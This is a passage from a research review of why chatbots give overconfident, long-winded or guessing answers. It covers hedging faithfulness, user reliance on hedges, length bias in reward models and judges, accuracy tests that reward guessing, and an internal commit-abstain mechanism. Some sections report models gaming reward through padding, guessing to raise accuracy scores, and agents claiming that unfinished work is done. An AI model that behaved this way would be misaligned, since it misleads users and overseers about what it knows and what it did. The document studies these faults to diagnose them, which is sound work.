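where the average runs over the statements in the response. Suppose a chatbot replies "The record is 186", and eight of its 20 further answers give a different figure. Its confidence is 0.6. If readers take the plain statement as certain, its decisiveness is 1 and its faithfulness is 0.6. If it had replied "It's probably 186", and readers took that as a 70% chance, faithfulness would be 0.9. Needless hedging also lowers the score. A chatbot that gives 186 all 20 times but words it as a 40% chance scores 0.4.

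Faithfulness doesn't require the answer to be right. A chatbot that wrongly answers 184 every time and adds "definitely" is faithful, but it still misleads the quiz-writer. A tester who wants to protect users from errors also needs to compare the chatbot's stated confidence with how often it is correct.

Yona and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Google on two sets of factual questions. Without special instructions, none of the models hedged, even when their repeated answers disagreed. The researchers' overall score gives equal weight to every level of confidence. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5, because its faithfulness on each answer then equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 under this weighting. The models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when unsure helped only a little. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the sets.

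The overall score can reward a model for hedging everything. If a model worded every answer as a coin flip, its decisiveness would always be 0.5. The gap between 0.5 and the model's confidence averages 0.25 across confidences from 0 to 1, so the model would score 0.75, above every result in the study, even though its hedges would tell the reader nothing. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is therefore stronger evidence, and a tester should report it beside the average. Yona and colleagues found that this correlation was weak in two of the best cases, because the models sometimes hedged when they were confident and answered decisively when they weren't.

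### Later studies of faithfulness

Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions, and again found that models mostly failed to match their words to their uncertainty. Methods designed to bring confidence closer to accuracy could make this match worse. The researchers improved faithfulness by up to 61% by prompting the model to reflect on its confidence before wording its answer. People preferred the resulting answers to those produced by simply asking for uncertainty in 83% of comparisons. Part of the gain in faithfulness could come from wording all answers more moderately, for the reason given above.

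These studies may be unfair to models because they assume that models use "perhaps" to express the same level of confidence as people do. A model that used "perhaps" only when it was 90% sure would confuse new users, but regular users could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models use each phrase at a consistent level of confidence. For each phrase, they averaged a model's confidence over all the sentences in which it used the phrase, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence in new sentences.

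For GPT-5, the prediction was off by an average of 0.11 on questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from other sets. A user who had learned what "likely" indicates in GPT-5's answers on one subject would often misread it in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but this doesn't make its hedges more useful. The errors were small because its phrases all went with similar levels of confidence.

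Most models seemed to rank phrases in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability came from sentences without a hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the average correlation between the rankings for different question sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For such models, the presence of a hedge is more informative than its wording.

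Gani and colleagues scored how confident the wording was in each step of reasoning models' written reasoning. They then estimated the model's actual confidence in the step in three ways: from its internal activity, from the probabilities of its words, and from how often it continued in the same way when restarted from that point. Training models to reason didn't by itself make their wording match their estimated confidence better, and prompts that helped ordinary models mostly failed.

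The three estimates often disagreed. On a set of very hard expert questions, the average confidence of the model QwQ-32B was 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70 by the three estimates, while the decisiveness of its wording averaged 0.55. The wording was much too cautious by the first estimate but nearly right by the second. The model answered only 11% of the questions correctly. Confidence in a step isn't the same as confidence in the final answer, but the figures show that hedged wording can match a model's internal confidence fairly well even when most of its answers are wrong.

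Two other projects try to correct the wording. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models on answers whose hedges already match the models' uncertainty. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites a model's answers so that the wording fits a separate estimate of confidence. The rewritten answers can only be as well calibrated as that estimate, and the best estimate in the study required the model to answer each question several times.

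### Rhetoric that outruns the evidence

An essay can sound authoritative without words like "definitely". In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) counted rhetorical devices and expressions of doubt in 225 argumentative texts, 75 each by human experts, human non-experts and language models. Bakhshi separates genuine markers of uncertainty, such as "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds thoughtful without identifying what is uncertain. An example is ending on "remains an open question" when the evidence has settled the question.

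For each text, Bakhshi calculates

divergence = (rhetorical devices × performed hesitancy) ÷ (genuine markers + 1),

with each quantity counted per sentence. Divergence averaged 0.017 for the models, 0.012 for the non-experts and 0.009 for the experts. The models used 11.4 markers of performed hesitancy per 100 sentences, about twice as many as either human group. They also grouped things in threes about seven times per text, compared with fewer than four times for the experts.

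The results are useful for describing style, but they're weak evidence of miscalibration because nobody checked whether the claims in the texts were true or well supported. A language model did the coding, without a full check against human coders. The prompt also told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", which may have produced some of the hesitant phrases.

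Bakhshi's formula for comparing genuine and performed markers can also mislead. It divides genuine markers by performed markers plus one, and Bakhshi treats a result below 1 as a sign that performed markers dominate. All three groups scored below 0.3, even though each used more genuine markers than performed ones. The models, for example, had 24.2 genuine markers per 100 sentences, more than twice their number of performed ones. Because the rates per sentence are so small, adding one to the divisor greatly lowers the score, so a tester should report the two counts separately.

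A model can add many hedges without helping the reader see which claims are doubtful. The framework does draw attention to this fault, which a count of hedges would miss.

### Missing caveats in public information

In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its chatbot benchmark. Full Fact's staff asked several leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

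Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Such answers are overconfident, even if they contain no words like "certainly", because they leave out a necessary limit. Someone in Scotland who reads an unqualified rule that holds only in England has no reason to check it.

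Repeating the questions daily also reveals uncertainty that a single user can't see. If a chatbot's answer to the same question changes from day to day but its wording stays equally firm, the wording doesn't reflect how unsettled the answer is. Full Fact scores consistency partly for this reason. Its transparency criterion combines expressing uncertainty with citing sources and separating fact from opinion, so it doesn't give a rate of overconfidence. The 22 questions are also too few to represent everything people ask.

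### What users complain about

Another approach is to study the faults users report. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an AI agent carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect. They found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 categories. One category, expressing more certainty than was warranted, contained 237 failures (3.6%).

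That share is a poor guide to how common the fault is. People post about failures that annoy them, and they can't complain about a confident error they never discover. Mittal and colleagues state that the posts don't measure prevalence, and their survey supports this. They showed experienced users short scenarios of each failure, and 13 of the 17 who considered unwarranted certainty had experienced it. Across the 23 categories, how often a failure appeared on Reddit barely correlated with how many survey participants had experienced it. The survey is small, and nearly half of its 73 participants were software engineers, so it doesn't establish a rate for the public either.

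The category is also narrow because it excludes reports of actions that the agent never took, which were a separate category with 10.3% of the failures. An agent that says "All 15 files are updated" after changing 14 has also expressed unwarranted certainty. A tester who compares complaint rates should check which of these cases each study counts.

### Whether hedges change what people do

Better wording protects users only if they respond to it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested this by showing people answers introduced by different phrases. The table gives some of the reliance rates they reported in *Relying on the Unreliable*.

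| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I am not confident, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It's highly likely it's" | 77% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People rarely relied on answers that expressed strong doubt, but they relied on mildly doubtful ones more than half the time. The differences between similar phrases mean little, since most of the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. People also relied heavily on answers with no marker of certainty. They treated plain statements much like confident ones, which is a good reason to code plain statements as confident.

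Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Kim and others that also suggests expressions of uncertainty can reduce overreliance. But less reliance isn't always better. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and begins every answer with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", most users will reject answers that would have helped them.

### How AI advice affects "I don't know"

Access to a chatbot can also change how willing people are to admit they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let people leave any question unanswered.

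The researchers wanted the AI advice to be wrong, so they chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In four of the experiments, they showed answers that the model had given earlier. Following good advice is sensible, so only bad advice could show whether people accept an answer too readily. The table gives the percentage of responses that amounted to "I don't know". Participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

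| Experiment | How the advice appeared | Payment for accuracy | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | No | 36 | 6 |
| 1b | On request, recorded | No | 44 | 3 |
| 2 | On request, recorded | No | 17 | 1 |
| 2 | On request, recorded | Yes | 21 | 2 |
| 3 | On request, recorded | No | 32 | 2 |
| 3 | On request, recorded | Yes | 41 | 8 |
| 4 | Automatically, recorded | No | 35 | 1 |
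| 4 | Automatically, recorded | Yes | 39 | 7 |

The largest fall, from 44% to 3%, was in experiment 1b. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9% across the unpaid groups in the later experiments. Replacing "I don't know" with wrong answers would not have changed the share of right answers, so the bad advice must also have stopped some people from giving right answers. Average confidence in the unpaid groups rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in experiment 2, the only one that measured it.

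Payment made people more careful. They requested advice less often, and their accuracy with AI rose by five to seven percentage points. They still gave far fewer "I don't know" responses than people without AI. Larger rewards, or a risk to their reputation, might have had a stronger effect.

The accuracy figures don't estimate how much harm chatbots do in ordinary use, because the researchers made sure the advice was bad. Stronger models often answered most of the same questions correctly. The fall in "I don't know" responses is more informative, but the experiments can't show whether it would be as large with advice that is usually right. No group received advice from a person or a search engine, so the experiments also can't show that the effect is specific to AI.

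Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't vary the wording of the advice, so the results don't show that confident wording caused the effect. Their coding counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer, so some participants who answered may still have expressed doubt. They had planned to check the coding with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but neither model could reliably distinguish answers from admissions of ignorance. Automated coding of much subtler hedges needs to be checked at least as carefully.

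To find out whether a chatbot's wording helps its users, a tester can show different groups the same mixture of right and wrong answers. One group sees the answers alone, another sees them with the chatbot's own hedges, and a third sees them with longer explanations but no hedges. The tester records how often each group accepts the right answers and the wrong ones. Good hedges should reduce acceptance of wrong answers much more than of right ones. If both fall equally, the hedges have only made people more suspicious. If the longer explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers, the extra text is giving people unwarranted confidence in them.

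## How to trace the failures to training and evaluation

Long answers, missing clarifying questions and overconfident wording could all have the same cause. When raters compare two replies, they may prefer a long, definite one to one that is short, hedges or asks a question. If developers train and select a model on such comparisons, it could pick up all three habits.

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and a fault may arise at any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate sample conversations. In preference optimisation, it learns to produce responses that people or other models rated higher. Throughout, developers use test scores to decide which version to keep.

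### Replaying human conversations with a model

Shaikh and colleagues (2023) measured how often models use grounding acts, then looked for the training stage responsible. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a charitable donation. For each message that person wrote, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and told it to write the next message in the same role, so they had a human message and a model message from the same context. GPT-4 then classified the messages, after doing well on a sample the researchers had labelled by hand.

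The table shows the percentage of messages that contained each act.

| Setting | Follow-up questions: people | GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgements: people | GPT-3.5 | Clarifying questions: people | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Teaching | 12.0 | 11.6 | 16.6 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Persuasion | 8.2 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. A simple average of the nine comparisons in the table gives 73%. The gap varies, and in teaching the model asked follow-up questions almost as often as people did.

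The counting method also widens the gap, because a message counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else. A supporter's "Ah, I see" counted, but a model's message that expressed understanding and then gave advice did not. The model may therefore have had fewer acknowledgements partly because it said too much in each message.

The researchers read a sample of 160 messages in which a person had used a grounding act and GPT-3.5 had not. About 44% of the omissions were acknowledgements that would have shown empathy, 39% were follow-up questions, and only 8% were questions that would have resolved a specific ambiguity. The study is good evidence that GPT-3.5 behaved differently from a human supporter, but weaker evidence about how it handled ambiguous questions.

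Shaikh and colleagues also checked whether the model used grounding acts at the same points as people. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-3.5 averaged about 11 for follow-up questions, 11 for acknowledgements and 0 for clarifying questions. Two people given the same emotional-support conversations averaged only about 37, so a model can't reasonably be expected to score near 100.

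### What changed at each stage of training

OpenAI doesn't publish its training process in enough detail to show which stage reduced grounding acts, so the researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B. They saved ten versions during supervised fine-tuning and ten during preference optimisation, then replayed the emotional-support conversations with each. Supervised fine-tuning had no detectable effect on agreement with people. Agreement fell as preference optimisation went on, and its correlation with the amount of training was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

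These correlations are less conclusive than they look because each comes from ten versions of one model in a single training run. Preference optimisation also started from the fine-tuned version with the highest agreement, so agreement was likely to decline somewhat by chance alone, though chance wouldn't explain a steady fall.

The correlations also concern where the grounding acts occurred, not how often. After preference optimisation, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of messages to 16.0%, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1% and clarifying questions from 0.5% to 0.9%. In this experiment, preference optimisation made the model worse at placing grounding acts but did not make them rarer overall.

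In a second set of models, which other researchers had trained on human preferences, the number of grounding acts did fall, by an average of 7% or 12% depending on the training method, and agreement with people fell by about 40%. The drop in agreement is therefore not specific to one model or one set of preferences.

The preference data may explain this. In UltraFeedback, the dataset the researchers used to train Mistral, 13.77% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. Training on these pairs gives a model a small but repeated signal against asking questions. The count included every kind of question, even a closing "Would you like to know more?", so it doesn't show that raters disliked clarifying questions in particular. UltraFeedback's preferences are also synthetic, so they are indirect evidence of what people want.

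Shaikh and colleagues blame the practice of rating one reply at a time. A clarifying question is useful because it leads to a better answer later, but a rater who sees a single reply never sees that answer. If one reply to the quiz-writer gives a basketball record and another asks "By a player or a team?", only the first looks like a complete answer to the rater.

The researchers also tried to correct GPT-3.5 with a prompt that told it to ask clarifying questions when necessary, use follow-up questions and acknowledge what the user had said. In emotional support, follow-up questions rose from 10.8% of messages to 42.3%, which was 50% more than people asked. A tester who only counted questions would have judged the prompt a success, but Shaikh and colleagues describe the improvement in the model's agreement with people on when to ask as minimal. That is too harsh for follow-up questions, where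 kappa rose from 12 to 26. For clarifying questions, kappa fell from 0 to slightly below, so the model placed the few it asked no better than chance.

All these models are from 2023 or earlier. The method is more useful now than the percentages, since anyone can replay the same conversations with a current model.

### How a slight preference for length grows

Preference optimisation can turn a small bias in the ratings into a large change in behaviour. For length, this happens in four steps:

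1. Raters compare pairs of answers and choose the longer one slightly more often.
2. Developers train a reward model, a program that scores answers, to predict those choices. Length is easy to detect, so the reward model learns to use it as a sign of quality.
3. The chatbot learns to write answers that score highly. Adding text raises the score more reliably than improving the content does.
4. Developers ask another model to judge the finished chatbot. If that judge also favours long answers, the extra length looks like an improvement.

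The usual reward model gives each answer a score r and predicts that a rater will choose answer A over answer B with probability

P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) ÷ (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

Suppose raters prefer the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the longer answer higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20. This advantage is small, but the chatbot can gain it on every answer by writing more, even when raters would have preferred a short answer.

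*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the rise in reward during training came from longer answers. The researchers trained a small Llama model on three sets of preferences. Its average response grew from 100 tokens to 230 on general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions, and from 59 to 94 in dialogue. When they compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the rise in reward remained on general questions, compared with 53% on technical questions and 27% in dialogue.

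They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On general questions, model judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary preference optimisation. In dialogue, the figures were 64% with the length formula and 63% with the real reward model.

This doesn't mean that the judges' choices depended only on length. The model trained on the length formula averaged only 118 tokens on general questions, about half as many as the model with the ordinary reward. The longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons, so training for length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the model had to add description because a penalty for drifting too far from the original model ruled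 out mere repetition.

Removing the effect of length from the ratings proved difficult. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the general questions so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation between length and reward disappeared. But the reward model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, so it had learned little about these answers apart from their length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a similar result from 2025, in which two ways of removing length bias more than doubled failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Raters' preference for length is hard to separate from good judgement because length is partly a real sign of quality.

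### Correcting a comparison for length

Developers often use AlpacaEval to compare chatbots. In this test, a version of GPT-4 judges a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions against a baseline model's answers. The chatbot's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

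They first fit an equation that predicts the judge's choices:

P(win) = logistic(model + length + instruction),

where logistic(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). The model term represents how good the chatbot is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some tasks suiting one of them better. The length term is

φ × tanh((L_m − L_b) ÷ s),

where L_m and L_b are the lengths of the two answers, s is the typical spread of the difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge's choices of that chatbot. The function tanh flattens out for large differences, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. The researchers then set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

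Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is 1.0. The predicted win rate is logistic(0.6), or 65%. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the chatbot was winning only because its answers were longer.

The correction made the test much harder to manipulate. Before it, GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible. The corrected rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected ranking of models also agreed more closely with user votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

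The corrected score removes the advantage of long answers but does not penalise them. A chatbot that wrote three unnecessary paragraphs would get the same score without them, although a user has to read them. Dubois and colleagues also judge the score by how closely it matches users' votes, and those users may favour long answers too. Detecting excess length still requires a test such as YapBench.

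### Length bias in 2026

Model judges still favour longer answers, though how strongly varies widely by language and model. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, looked at pairs of answers that people had rated as equally good. When a judge picked a winner, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, while two small models favoured them slightly less than people did. People often chose longer answers too, especially in Hindi.

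*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.3 places better in one set of questions. In a set of simulated consultations, the gain ranged from 1.7 places for short conversations to 3.0 for longer ones. The comparison controlled for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the order of the answers. It couldn't control for everything useful that a longer medical answer might contain, so not all of the gain is bias.

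One way to separate the two is to check whether the judge is right. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) calculates length bias as

accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter.

A judge that ignores length should score close to zero. The same study also tested whether judges of answers about images preferred the more informative answer even when it was wrong. The judges were more than 65% accurate when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but only slightly better than guessing when it was wrong in half of them. Rewarding information whether or not it is right could produce over-informative answers even if a developer had corrected for length.

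Length bias has changed more in reward models than in judges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer that a model had padded to nearly three times the length. A reward model without length bias should score each correct answer above the wrong one equally often. An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove length bias, favoured shorter answers and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

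The tools therefore still have a length bias, but it no longer always favours longer answers. This may help explain why newer chatbots in YapBench were only slightly wordier than older ones. A tester needs to test a long-winded model's reward model before concluding that the model learned the habit from it.

### Lower rewards for doubt

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models penalise hedges. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some of the same answers. Ideally, a plain right answer should score highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. Hedging would then slightly lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one.

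All five reward models scored wrong answers higher when they weren't hedged. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a chatbot on these scores would reward it for leaving out "I think" whether or not it knew the answer.

This is the most direct evidence that preference optimisation encourages overconfident wording. It also fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that calibration got worse between pretraining and the finished chat model. But Fein and colleagues did not train chatbots with the reward models they tested, so the size of the effect on a chatbot's wording is unknown. They also used questions with definite answers and one rather long hedge, and a rater might object less to a short one such as "probably".

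### Why guessing wins on a right-or-wrong test

Preference ratings are one incentive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary accuracy tests are another, because they teach models to guess. Their argument covers both why models make errors at all and why the errors survive later training.

A model that could produce only true statements could also be used to sort true statements from false ones, so producing them is at least as hard as sorting them. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the share of errors in a pretrained model's output is at least about twice its error rate at sorting. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday appears only once in the training text, nothing else in the text helps the model check it. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get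 at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This would happen even if the training text contained no mistakes. However, it applies only to pretrained models. Errors aren't inevitable in a finished chatbot, because it could learn to say "I don't know".

One explanation for why chatbots often guess instead of saying "I don't know" is that most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability p of being right can expect p points from answering and none from abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know" and usually has a higher expected score.

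Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade replies on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than an answer rated "fair" despite factual errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same argument for a general audience and gives the example of a chatbot that produced three different wrong titles for Kalai's doctoral thesis.

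### Making "I don't know" worth saying

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and state the rule in the question. If the developer wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t, the penalty for an error should be t ÷ (1 − t). The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t. Abstaining scores zero, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

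For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. The table compares the expected scores with those on an ordinary test.

| Chance of being right | Answering, ordinary test | Answering, 3-point penalty | "I don't know", either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence. Giving 0.75 points for an abstention and nothing for an error creates the same incentive as the 3-point penalty and may be easier to explain.

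Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some school examinations use. The newer part of the proposal is to give the model the scoring rule, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. Without the rule, the right level of caution is unclear, because the seriousness of an error depends on how the model is used. With the rule stated, one model can do well at every threshold by becoming more cautious as the penalty rises.

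### Tests of the argument

The version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table compares two OpenAI models, first with no scoring rule in the prompt and then with a rule that errors carry no penalty.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
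|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the models were given no rule about guessing, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When both were told to guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy. It answered almost all the questions it had previously declined, but this raised its right answers by only about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by 56. Its abstentions had therefore been sensible, even though an ordinary accuracy score penalized them.

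The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which each model answered a question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who cared about the accuracy ranking would have left the safeguard out. With a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score.

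Explaining the scoring in the prompt also helped without the safeguard. With a one-point penalty for errors, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Some of their guessing was therefore a default that an instruction could change. But when the penalty was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. They guessed too often even with the right incentive, which suggests that they overestimated their chances of being right.

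Kalai and colleagues also claim that the safeguard raised accuracy when the model was told in the prompt that errors carried no penalty. That comparison isn't quite fair, because in that case the safeguard picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

### Objections to the scoring explanation

These experiments show that accuracy scores favour guessing and that models respond to a stated scoring rule. But none of them involved training a model, so they don't show how much of current models' guessing results from developers pursuing accuracy scores. A direct test would train two copies of a model identically, except that only one lost points for errors, then compare how often they guessed when the prompt stated no scoring rule.

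Differences between models are another difficulty for the incentive explanation. All the leading developers publish results on much the same tests, yet Artificial Analysis measured guessing rates from 4% to 59% in autumn 2026. GPT-5-mini abstained on most of SimpleQA, although it is scored on the same leaderboards as o4-mini. Even if the tests create an incentive to guess, a developer can evidently resist it.

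Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training reduced abstention. This finding fits the explanation better, provided that the training rewarded only correct final answers. The drop in abstention could also have other causes, such as too few unanswerable questions in the training material.

Kalai and colleagues raise some objections themselves. Users rarely state how sure a chatbot should be before it answers, so a test with an open rubric is less like ordinary use. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves out replies that hedge, omit a doubtful detail or ask a question. Their mathematics doesn't cover ambiguity either. It defines an error using only the question and the reply, so if someone asks about phones and means landlines, a correct answer about mobile phones counts as valid.

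A scoring rule for ambiguous questions would therefore need a hidden intention for each question, like those of Baan and colleagues' simulated users. Right-or-wrong scoring discourages clarifying questions, since a reply that only asks a question gets no points. But adding only a penalty for errors would still give a good clarifying question the same score as a bare refusal.

Ordinary tests can also encourage wordiness. Kalai and colleagues note that models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. A guess is then more likely to earn a point with a long explanation.

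### How a model commits to an answer

Training and scoring can explain why a model learned to guess, but not what happens inside the model when it guesses. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model answerable questions and unanswerable ones, including questions about the future and about passages that left out the necessary fact.

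Before a model writes its first token, it assigns every possible token a score. The researchers compared the highest-scoring token that could begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know", with the highest-scoring token of any other kind. The difference is the margin:

margin = best score for answering − best score for abstaining.

A margin of zero or more means the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched the full reply 97.6% of the time, so the decision was usually settled before the model wrote anything.

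The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models therefore had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the margin still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

A model processes text through a series of layers, each with many small components. Nguyen and colleagues identified the components that affected the margin by learning which ones they could switch off without harming the decision. A median of 5% of components mattered. Those that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted mostly in the last fifth of the layers. On questions that a model wrongly answered, the late push towards abstaining was too weak to cancel the earlier push towards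 answering.

The researchers then strengthened each group to check that it affected behaviour. Moderately strengthening the abstaining components cut wrong attempts at unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised needless abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 42%. Strengthening the answering components had the reverse effect.

Given those starting figures, the problem looks more like trouble telling the two kinds of question apart than a constant tendency to answer. The models declined 32% of answerable questions, so they held back needlessly about as often as they answered wrongly. A small classifier that read the same components supports this view, because it used information that the models' final decisions didn't. It made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margins, and cut needless abstentions to 13%.

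The labels "answering" and "abstaining" also simplify what the components do. Removing the answering components made the models answer more often, because it damaged their ability to tell the questions apart.

Nguyen and colleagues examined only finished chat models, so their study can't show where the mechanism came from, including whether preference optimisation or right-or-wrong scoring strengthened the early push to answer. They also left out wrong answers to answerable questions, which include most of the confident errors that users meet. The method fits clarifying questions poorly too, because a reply that begins "Do you mean a player or a team?" doesn't open with a standard phrase of abstention and would probably count as an answer by the margin.

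### Which faults each cause explains

The evidence points to several causes, most of which act after pretraining.

| Cause | What it helps to explain | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Raters judge one reply at a time | Few clarifying and follow-up questions | Needless or badly placed questions |
| Raters, reward models or judges favour length | Excess length, and some over-informative answers | Why a model adds one irrelevant fact and not another |
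| Reward models penalise hedges | Wrong answers in plain, unhedged wording | Models that are underconfident |
| Tests give no credit for abstaining | Guessing instead of abstaining or asking | Guessing that continues when errors carry a stated penalty |
| Some facts are rare in the training text | Wrong answers to obscure questions | Why the model words them confidently |
| The model combines its internal signals badly | Answering and abstaining on the wrong questions | Which part of training produced the weakness |

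Refusals don't appear to share a cause with over-informative answers and miscalibrated confidence, because preferences for long, definite answers and tests that reward guessing should both make refusals rarer. Where refusals are frequent, the more likely causes are safety training, a provider's filter or a prompt that presents refusal as a standard response.

If the other faults had a single cause, models with more of one would tend to have more of the rest. Results so far show little sign of this. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the least excess length of the 76 models in YapBench, while GPT-3.5 was badly overconfident on medical questions. These results come from separate studies and possibly different versions of the model, so they are only a reason not to assume that a brief model is also well calibrated.

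A developer with access to the training process can test for shared causes directly:

1. Run the same tests for length, clarifying questions, abstention and calibration on the model after each stage of training. A fault that appears between two stages probably comes from the later one.
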